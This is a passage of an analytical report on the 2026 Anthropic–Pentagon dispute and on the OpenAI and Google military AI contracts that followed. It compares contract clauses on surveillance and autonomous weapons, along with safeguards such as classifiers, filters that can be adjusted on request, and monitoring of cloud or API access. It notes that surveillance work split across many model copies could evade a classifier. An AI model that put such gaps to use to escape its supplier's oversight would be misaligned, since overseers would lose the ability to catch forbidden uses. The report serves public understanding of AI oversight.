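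Qualifications like these would cancel a prohibition. If a contract bars mass surveillance except where the Pentagon deems it appropriate, the Pentagon can conduct it whenever it wishes. If the contract bars only unlawful surveillance, it adds nothing to the law, which Anthropic already considered inadequate. Amodei made the same objection in an email to Michael shortly before the government acted, saying that the latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

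Circlo reports a more specific disagreement, saying the talks broke down when officials asked Anthropic to strike a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The site attributes this to an internal message from Amodei, so it is one side's account at second hand. It is plausible, because the phrase describes his most frequent example, the mass analysis of data that the government has bought. If the Pentagon did insist on removing those words, the two sides disagreed about an actual use of Claude as well as about who should have the final say.

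### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. The court adopted Heck's account of the meeting, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not describe the company's models as unsafe. Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defense, according to Albergotti.

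Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies' output for national defense, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. A senior official told reporters afterwards that Hegseth would do both.

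Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. A product can be both if the military depends heavily on a supplier it does not trust, which is roughly what Michael feared. But it would be strange to force a company to supply a model if officials seriously believed the company might sabotage it, so the threats make more sense as two ways of pressuring Anthropic.

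Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and was free to choose another supplier, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to its request. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers and to keep Claude available, with the two limits, for as long as the military needed it. Michael responded on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to "personally control the US Military", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

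At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even business unrelated to defense, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

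The orders did not change Anthropic's position. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 5 March, described productive recent talks about ways to work together that kept the "two narrow exceptions" (Fortune, 2026). Michael had emailed Amodei the day before that "I think we are very close here", but now said there was no active negotiation. Later that month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought a deal had been very close. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss until the company accepted any lawful use. Anthropic still defended both prohibitions in its April brief and has not publicly given up either since.

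## OpenAI's agreement: lawful use with the company's safeguards kept in place

OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use clause that Anthropic had refused, but it says it kept the right to run its own safeguards on the models it supplied. The company has published only a few sentences of the contract.

### Three days of talks

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a deal with Under Secretary Emil Michael by phone on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline. They had a rough framework within a day, according to Frenkel, Metz and Barnes in *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times report based on interviews with a dozen people who knew about the talks. OpenAI agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes and won the right to put technical limits on them. Michael therefore had an alternative while he was still negotiating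 with Anthropic.

On the morning of 27 February, Altman publicly sided with Anthropic. He told CNBC that the two companies shared "the few red lines" and that the Pentagon should not be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). That afternoon he told OpenAI's staff that an agreement was emerging. Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026) describes the meeting, based on a written summary and an attendee's account. Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the company's term for the layers of technical and human controls between a model and its users. He said the government would not force OpenAI to make a model perform a task it had refused, and was willing to name the company's red lines in the contract.

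He was still settling details with Michael at 10 p.m., and announced the deal on X soon afterwards. Altman wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force", and "reflects them in law and policy", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). Anthropic wanted more than existing law and policy. "Human responsibility" is also a loose phrase, since it could mean only that someone answers for an attack afterwards, as Glover (2026) points out in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

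Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, explained on LinkedIn why the Pentagon had agreed. She said officials told the company to build its models however it wanted and refuse whatever it wanted, but "just don't try to govern our operational decisions through usage policies". That fits Michael's objection to a supplier's veto. It fits less well with his fear that a model might refuse a request during a raid, because a ChatGPT model with working safeguards could also refuse. Personal relations may also have mattered. People who knew about the talks told Frenkel and colleagues that Michael preferred Altman, who had courted the Trump administration, to Amodei.

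OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. But offering Anthropic the same terms would probably not have ended the dispute. OpenAI's deal contained much or all of the wording that Anthropic had turned down, according to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentary that relies partly on private sources.

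### The clauses OpenAI published

On 28 February OpenAI selected and published two paragraphs that it called the relevant language of the contract. The Intercept does not report whether they appear in the redacted contract that the government later released. Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation, but a few days later she told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

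The opening sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It adds no limit beyond existing law. OpenAI might argue that its own safeguards count as safety protocols, but the published text does not define the term. The sentence may also weaken the clauses after it. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous Astral Codex Ten post written in consultation with an expert in national security law, interprets those clauses as not automatically overriding it. A State Department official likewise described the contract as permitting "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

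The weapons sentence bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" only if a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. No statute does, and the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment. Likewise, the system may not take over "other high-stakes decisions" if existing rules require a person's approval. Another sentence cites the directive by number and date and repeats its requirement for rigorous testing before deployment.

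If the Pentagon ignored its directive, it would also breach these clauses, and OpenAI could terminate the contract. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, though several lawyers doubt this.

For intelligence work, any handling of "private information" must comply with laws and directives that the Pentagon already had to obey. These are the Fourth Amendment; the National Security Act of 1947, the basic statute for the intelligence agencies; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs wiretapping for intelligence purposes; Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence collection; and Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose".

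The contract then bars "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents) "as consistent with these authorities". Read literally, this allows monitoring under some constraint. OpenAI's spokesperson Kate Waters described a broader ban, saying that nobody could use the system on Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", according to the website techyes. Glover quotes Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who thinks words such as "unconstrained" and "generalized" do not amount to a complete prohibition and leave the company's leaders with options.

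The last published sentence rules out use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act, passed in 1878, generally keeps the armed forces out of civilian policing. Congress has made exceptions, which the clause also allows, notably the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against serious unrest.

Mulligan defended this approach, writing that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" language but had made the Pentagon list the laws that constrained it. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, sees less benefit in the list. *Military AI Policy by Contract* argues that limits set by reference to other rules leave interpretation to the Pentagon. An outright prohibition would have given OpenAI a contract term it could interpret itself.

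### The backlash and the 2 March additions

Critics focused on commercially acquired data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, shared Amodei's worry that analyzing lawfully purchased data in bulk could amount to mass surveillance, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*. The original contract covered only "private information". That would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data unprotected, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

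OpenAI's first answer to this criticism was wrong. When someone on X asked Mulligan, a key figure in the talks, whether the Pentagon might use the models to analyze commercial data at scale, she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". But Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location data without warrants and had written a memo arguing that it didn't need them. Mulligan's reply suggests that OpenAI had either misunderstood or misdescribed the practice that worried Anthropic most.

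Some OpenAI employees objected. One, Leo Gao, called the contract's guardrails "not really operative except as window dressing". Hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300%.

On 2 March Altman told employees, "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". In the memo, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, he explained that the company had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid a much worse outcome, but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had gone back to Michael to rework the contract, and that day he published two new sentences:

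- Consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals.
- The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of them, including through buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The second sentence is the only published clause clearly meant to restrict something the law allows. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote that limiting the use of commercial datasets in this way "goes beyond current (bad) law", in remarks that thezvi reproduces. Carson also thought that a determined government lawyer could argue most of the limit away. Its force depends on how the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are interpreted, and on whether the Pentagon regards searching data it already owns as surveillance. Charlie Bullock of the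 Institute for Law & AI welcomed the additions as a "significant improvement" on surveillance, but noted that they did nothing about autonomous weapons.

Three days earlier, the Pentagon had refused Anthropic a similar limit. In the last hours of those talks, Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, according to people who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but it wanted a legally binding promise about commercial data.

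A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". OpenAI's version may also have been easier to accept because it restricts only deliberate surveillance. Anthropic's proposed wording is not public, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

The Pentagon also "affirmed", according to OpenAI, that its intelligence agencies would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Mulligan named the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. This could be a substantial restriction, because some of these agencies buy data on Americans or intercept their communications. But OpenAI has not published any contract language for it. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the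 contract, since it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work such as that for the war in Iran. (Carson co-founded a political action committee that Anthropic partly funds.)

Intelligence agencies could get around even a binding exclusion. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks whether an agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a task on its behalf, or gain access through a joint task force. The exclusion also may not last, since Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

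It is also uncertain when the additions took effect. Unnamed sources told Axios at the time that the two sides had not formally signed them. OpenAI presents them as part of its agreement, but the contract the government released is dated 27 February, before Altman announced them. In September a spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected the company's red lines, but he did not supply the text.

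Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned on 7 March despite the additions. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

### Three red lines and the safeguards behind them

OpenAI lists three red lines for its military work. It rules out using its models for mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically, as in "social credit" schemes that score citizens on their behavior. The first two match Anthropic's, and OpenAI presents the third as going further.

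OpenAI's red lines, as stated, are broader than the published contract clauses. The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract restricts the use of weapons only where some rule requires human control. A social credit scheme would cross a red line, but it would not breach the clause on high-stakes decisions unless an existing rule required a person to approve the scores. OpenAI relies on its safeguards to close gaps like these.

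OpenAI says that under the agreement its models run only in cloud data centers, not on drones or other devices in the field, so requests pass through systems the company controls. It trains the models to refuse some requests and runs classifiers, smaller models that check what the main model is doing and can block it. OpenAI can update the classifiers as it learns of new problems. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside military staff, and cleared safety researchers are also "in the loop".

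Suppose an analyst asks a model to use purchased phone records to identify who attended a protest and where they live. If the only safeguard is a usage policy, the model may simply answer, and the supplier may never find out. A classifier could block the request before the analyst gets a reply. Mulligan was making this point when she wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

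The argument assumes that the safeguards can detect a forbidden use. Understanding AI points out that a surveillance program would naturally divide its work among many copies of a model, and each copy might process too little to identify the program's purpose. An engineer might notice, but speaking up about a classified program would put their career at some risk and possibly bring legal trouble. Critics also reply that a model kept in the cloud could still steer a drone remotely.

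The released contract supports part of OpenAI's account. It provides for company engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. But the unredacted text describes the engineers helping government staff install and use the system, not monitoring how staff use it. Any power to monitor use may be in the redacted "System Oversight" section.

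It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request that crosses a red line. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, and Altman told staff that the government would accept refusals, but none of the published clauses grants that right. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safeguards blocked a use that the lawful-use clause permitted. In a January memorandum, Hegseth called for models free from "usage policy constraints", a phrase that could cover technical limits as well as written ones. OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates" in a draft that the company rejected.

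Under the terms added on 2 March, a classifier that blocked the tracking of Americans through purchased data would be enforcing the contract, so the Pentagon could less easily call it interference with lawful operations. No comparable published term covers a lawful autonomous weapon, so if OpenAI's safeguards blocked one, the company would have to rely on its discretion over the safety stack.

### The claim to "more guardrails" than Anthropic

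OpenAI wrote that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It said that other AI companies had reduced or removed their technical safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was judging from limited information because it believed that antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, according to thezvi.

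That commentary disputes the claim and describes Claude Gov as having much the same protections: the model refused some requests, classifiers could block or flag others, and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. But the federal court in San Francisco later found that Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its prohibitions. If OpenAI controls its safeguards as fully as it says, it has a protection that Anthropic lacked.

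Anthropic's contract was stronger, though, because it ruled out more uses. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance even where the law allowed them, whereas OpenAI's published terms restrict autonomous weapons only where another rule already does. OpenAI's claim is still plausible if it refers only to the number of safeguards.

Altman told OpenAI staff on 3 March, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. In remarks that Tillipman quotes, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor,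 presumably xAI, to effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

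## Google's April 2026 agreement: stated limits without a veto

Google agreed to allow any lawful use of its models two months after OpenAI did. Its agreement reportedly mentions the two uses that Anthropic had prohibited, but the wording probably does not forbid them. Google also reportedly promised to help the government adjust its models' safeguards, whereas OpenAI says it alone controls the safeguards on its own models.

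### What is known, and from whom

The agreement's text is secret. A Pentagon official and a Google spokesperson confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, and an unnamed person said it was signed at 4 p.m. on 27 April. Google described it as an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. It is unclear how the November agreement relates to the July 2025 prototype award.

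Almost all the reported wording comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. The lawful-use clause has the best support. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that an official in Under Secretary Emil Michael's office confirmed it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also cites confirmation from an unnamed source, who may be the same person who spoke to The Information. Google has said it provides access through an API (explained below), but nobody has confirmed the other contract terms on the record.

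In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the agreement, and there is no public sign of a release since. The Google documents The Intercept already had do not seem to include the April deal. They contain no "System Oversight" section like the one in OpenAI's February contract, but that is weak evidence about what the April deal contains.

| Subject | Google's reported term | Source for Google's term | OpenAI's counterpart |
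|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "any lawful government purpose" | Unnamed sources and an unnamed Pentagon official | "all lawful purposes" |
| Domestic surveillance | "should not" happen on a mass scale without appropriate human oversight | One unnamed source | "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on US persons |
| Autonomous weapons | "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | One unnamed source | Forbidden only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
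| Military decisions | No right to control or veto lawful ones | One unnamed source | No published clause |
| Safeguards | Google helps adjust them at the government's request | One unnamed source | OpenAI claims "full discretion" |
| Access | API access to commercial models | Google's spokesperson | Cloud only, with OpenAI running the safeguards |

The two lawful-use clauses are nearly identical, but OpenAI's published text also lists laws and directives that the Pentagon must follow. The reports on Google's agreement mention no such list. OpenAI claims that its list holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stood when the agreement was signed, even if they later change. Lawyers doubt this, but Google could not make the same claim on the reported terms. If Congress or the Pentagon loosened a rule, more uses would count as lawful under Google's agreement.

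### "Should not" and "shall not"

The agreement comes closest to a red line in its sentence on surveillance and weapons. The two sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, including the choice of their targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Reuters took this wording from The Information.

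In a contract, "shall not" creates a duty. If the Pentagon agreed that it "shall not" use a model for mass surveillance and then did, it would be in breach, and the supplier could terminate the contract or go to court. "Should not" normally expresses advice. "Not intended for" describes a product's purpose without placing any obligation on the buyer. A car's manual may state that the car is not intended for racing, but an owner who races it has not broken the contract of sale.

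Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said Google's wording signals that such uses would be unwelcome but does not make them a breach of contract, The Decoder reports. Google might reply that the words "the parties agree" must have some effect, since courts try to give meaning to every part of a contract, but a statement of what both sides expected is still much weaker than a promise.

If Google's sentence used a stronger verb, it would restrict weapons more than OpenAI's clause does, because it covers the selection of targets as well as the attack and doesn't depend on another rule requiring human control. OpenAI's text is better on surveillance, since its additions of 2 March use "shall not" and cover data bought from brokers. The phrase about human oversight in Google's sentence seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so the sentence may not even advise against mass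 surveillance that an official properly supervises.

"Appropriate" is also vague. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that oversight could count as appropriate even if no person intervenes between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

Google proposed this language. The Information reported during the talks that the company wanted additional terms to prevent both uses without "appropriate" human oversight and control. The Pentagon was therefore willing to let the contract address these uses. Nobody has reported whether Google first asked for "shall not" and then conceded, or offered the weaker verb from the start.

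### The sentence about vetoes

Another reported term denies Google any "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". This gives Michael the assurance he had demanded from Anthropic, that a supplier would not interfere in operations.

The term denying Google a veto would not necessarily have cancelled a firm prohibition, since its prohibitions gave Anthropic no say over particular missions either. But the sentence stating Google's limits was probably too weak to be a prohibition, and the veto term removes most of the remaining doubt.

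If an operations center used Gemini to choose targets and an officer glanced at each list before the strike, Google might consider that too little oversight. The Pentagon could answer that the contract only advises against such use, that its officers judge what oversight is appropriate, and that the strike was a lawful operational decision. Google could still object to an unlawful operation, because the no-veto term covers only lawful decisions. But Google would have to find out about the operation and show that it was unlawful.

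OpenAI has published no equivalent term, although Altman told staff in March that the company had no say in operational decisions. Google and OpenAI may therefore have equally little influence over a particular mission, but OpenAI at least has some mandatory clauses to cite if it learns of a violation.

### Adjusting the safeguards

The biggest practical difference from OpenAI's agreement is that Google's reported terms require it to help adjust "safety settings and filters" when the government asks. If a filter stopped an analyst from ranking targets for a strike, Google would have to help change it on request, whereas OpenAI says it would decide whether to make the change.

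A customer may have good reasons to want this. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents would hinder staff who plan defenses against them, and the supplier might not know enough about their work to see the problem. But the reported duty goes beyond correcting such mistakes. Bullock interprets it as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that prevents a lawful use, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

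That may go further than the reported words, "help in adjusting", which leave unclear whether Google may refuse a particular request and whether it must retrain a model. Retraining matters because developers train some refusals into the model itself, and changing a setting may not remove them.

OpenAI told critics of its contract that technical controls could block a forbidden use before it happened. Google cannot make the same argument if the Pentagon can have Google's controls loosened. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's agreement as a whole appeared "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

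Nolan reports that legal experts considered Google's agreement the most permissive so far. It is plausibly more permissive than OpenAI's, but outsiders can't compare it with xAI's because xAI's terms are almost entirely unknown.

### What API access means

Google's spokesperson told Reuters that application programming interface (API) access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", was a responsible way to support national security. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The reference to commercial models suggests that Google is supplying the models it sells to businesses, not a military version like Anthropic's Claude Gov.

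The phrase may also suggest that Google can monitor how the military uses Gemini. In ordinary API use, requests travel to the supplier's computers, where the supplier can scan them for forbidden uses. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, resigned over the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) calls the phrase misleading and guesses that Google installs servers inside the government's closed network, with no connection to the company. The military's software would still reach Gemini through an API, but Google would see none of the requests.

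Turner does not claim to know this, but Google does sell such equipment. In May 2025 its cloud division announced that a system cut off from outside networks was authorized for secret military data, and that customers could run Gemini at the secret and top secret levels, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's wording, "including on Google infrastructure", also leaves room for models that run elsewhere.

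The reports on Google's agreement don't describe a role for Google staff like the one OpenAI claims for its cleared engineers. If Turner's guess is right, Google would rely on the Pentagon to tell it when a filter was causing trouble, and wouldn't find out when a filter missed a harmful request.

### Google's case for the deal

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended military work in a memo to staff on 28 April. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He did not directly confirm the contract or describe its safeguards, but he endorsed what he called a consensus that today's AI is not suitable for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight.

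Walker mainly argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies "benefit from responsible technologies". The Verge's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) takes the passage from the Financial Times. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a similar argument in an interview that Turner quotes, saying that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted.

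Turner replies that Google could accept all of this and still choose which uses to support. A democracy may need AI for missile defense without needing it to profile its own citizens. This is a good answer to the general argument for working with the military, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon would have agreed to such limits. Turner expected the Pentagon to refuse, and thought Google should then have declined the agreement.

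Google also defends the agreement by pointing to the other companies involved. Its spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that Google was proud to belong to "a broad consortium of leading AI labs and technology and cloud companies". The spokesperson said the work included logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. The lawful-use clause covers much more than these uses, which few people object to.

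The Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI, so a refusal by Google would probably not have kept AI out of any operation. That doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker terms than those OpenAI says it obtained. Google also called its terms "industry-standard", although the standard for classified work was only about two months old and Google was helping to set it. Michael similarly appealed to the number of companies involved after the May announcement, which he called "a statement by the biggest tech companies in the world".

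Refusing would also have carried risks for Google. Anthropic was in court over its blacklisting, and Hegseth's memorandum required lawful-use language in AI contracts by 8 July. In a memo he circulated at Google in March, Turner predicted that the company would give in, partly because it had many government contracts and faced antitrust cases. Walker's memo, as reported, mentions none of these pressures.

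The deal with Google gave the Pentagon another supplier and more use of Gemini, which its staff already had. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, told CNBC that Gemini saved "thousands of man hours on a weekly basis" and that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

### From Project Maven to the 2025 principles

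Google once gave up a Pentagon contract because its employees objected. Under Project Maven, it used machine learning to identify objects in images, as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains. The images came from drones, and the military used the analysis to help choose targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and several resigned. Palantir took over after Google let the contract lapse, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

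After the protest, Google published AI Principles, which listed "Applications we will not pursue". It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". According to Turner, these commitments led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year. DeepMind and its founders, including Hassabis, also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

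On 4 February 2025, Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The company now promises to maintain human oversight, respect international law and human rights, and weigh benefits against harms. Hassabis said in the interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the basic test was always whether the benefits "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". Turner objects that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can argue it away later.

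Turner is right that the change was real. Under the old list, a manager could reject a weapons project without weighing its benefits. The new test is also hard to apply under an any-lawful-use clause, because Google cannot weigh the harms of uses it doesn't know about and can only make one judgment about the Pentagon as a customer.

However, the 2018 list might not have ruled out the whole agreement. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and its principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Google could have sold it for translation or fuel planning without violating the list, but would have struggled to reconcile the list with a contract that also lets the Pentagon use the model for weapons and surveillance.

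Google still turns down some military projects. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The company officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. Such a review can stop a project with a stated purpose, but once the Pentagon has a general model on a classified network, it can start new projects without asking Google to review them.

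### The staff opposition

The protests began two months before the deal. In late February, about 250 employees in Google's AI research divisions signed a petition organized by Turner. They asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to stop an agreement that crossed Anthropic's two red lines. The Decoder reports that more than 900 Google employees publicly backed those red lines.

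Dean and other Google researchers then signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. This made the Pentagon more hesitant but did not obviously help anyone who wanted stricter terms. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, officials remembered Maven and feared that Google might back out again.

Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative. It would have required human control over "each engagement" (each attack) and barred the use of bulk data to profile people who were not already under investigation. It would have allowed missile defense, logistics and most intelligence analysis. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would have checked compliance. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have asked to see the legal memoranda behind each intended use. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who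 Turner says never gave him an assessment.

On 27 April, employees sent an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) counted more than 560 signatures, and other outlets soon reported more than 600. Quartz (2026) reported that more than 18 signatories held senior posts, from principal to vice president. Bloomberg reported the letter hours before Google signed the agreement.

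The signatories asked Pichai to reject all classified work, since harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. Rejecting all classified work would have stopped harmless work too, such as translation. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed because he preferred it to having no line.

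By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. That is about a quarter of the Maven petition's total. The researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one.

A few employees left:

- **René Mayrhofer**, a director responsible for the security of the Android operating system, announced his resignation in June. He wrote that "management has lost its moral compass", and called the decision "unavoidable", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*.
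- **Alex Turner** explained his departure publicly in July. He knew of only one other person, Mayrhofer, who had left over the deal by then.
- **Andreas Kirsch**, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not sufficient for safe use of AI in military and classified settings. He added that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and little knowledge of them, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's report.
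- **Sofia Liguori**, a DeepMind research engineer for three years, gave 20 October as her last day. She had been on leave since Google signed. She objected to the company's existing military contracts, not to speculative dangers from future AI, as Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, notes. Her reasons included Google's work with the Israeli military.

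According to EconoTimes, the BBC found others who had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. The known departures are too few to disrupt a company of Google's size, though even a few can matter in a research division, which depends more on particular people.

Nobody has reported any change to the agreement in response. Google has not announced the ethics board or published the contracts that the signatories asked for. In October it told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts under its usage policy and AI Principles, and that staff have safe channels for raising concerns. Liguori said that people at Google feared retaliation if they spoke up.

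Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that employees now have less influence, partly because layoffs have made them easier to ignore and managers hope AI may replace some engineers. She said Google also learned from 2018 and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which employees could have used to organize.

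## Does "lawful" rule out mass surveillance of Americans?

The Pentagon and OpenAI say that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and that a contract limited to lawful uses therefore forbids it too. The company wrote that the Pentagon "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal" and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks much of this surveillance is legal.

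Amodei and the Pentagon mean different things by "surveillance". Amodei includes buying records about Americans and having a model analyze them. The Pentagon buys such records from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, and does not regard even very large purchases as mass domestic surveillance. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's assurances hold only if these purchases do not count as surveillance.

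### What the law covers

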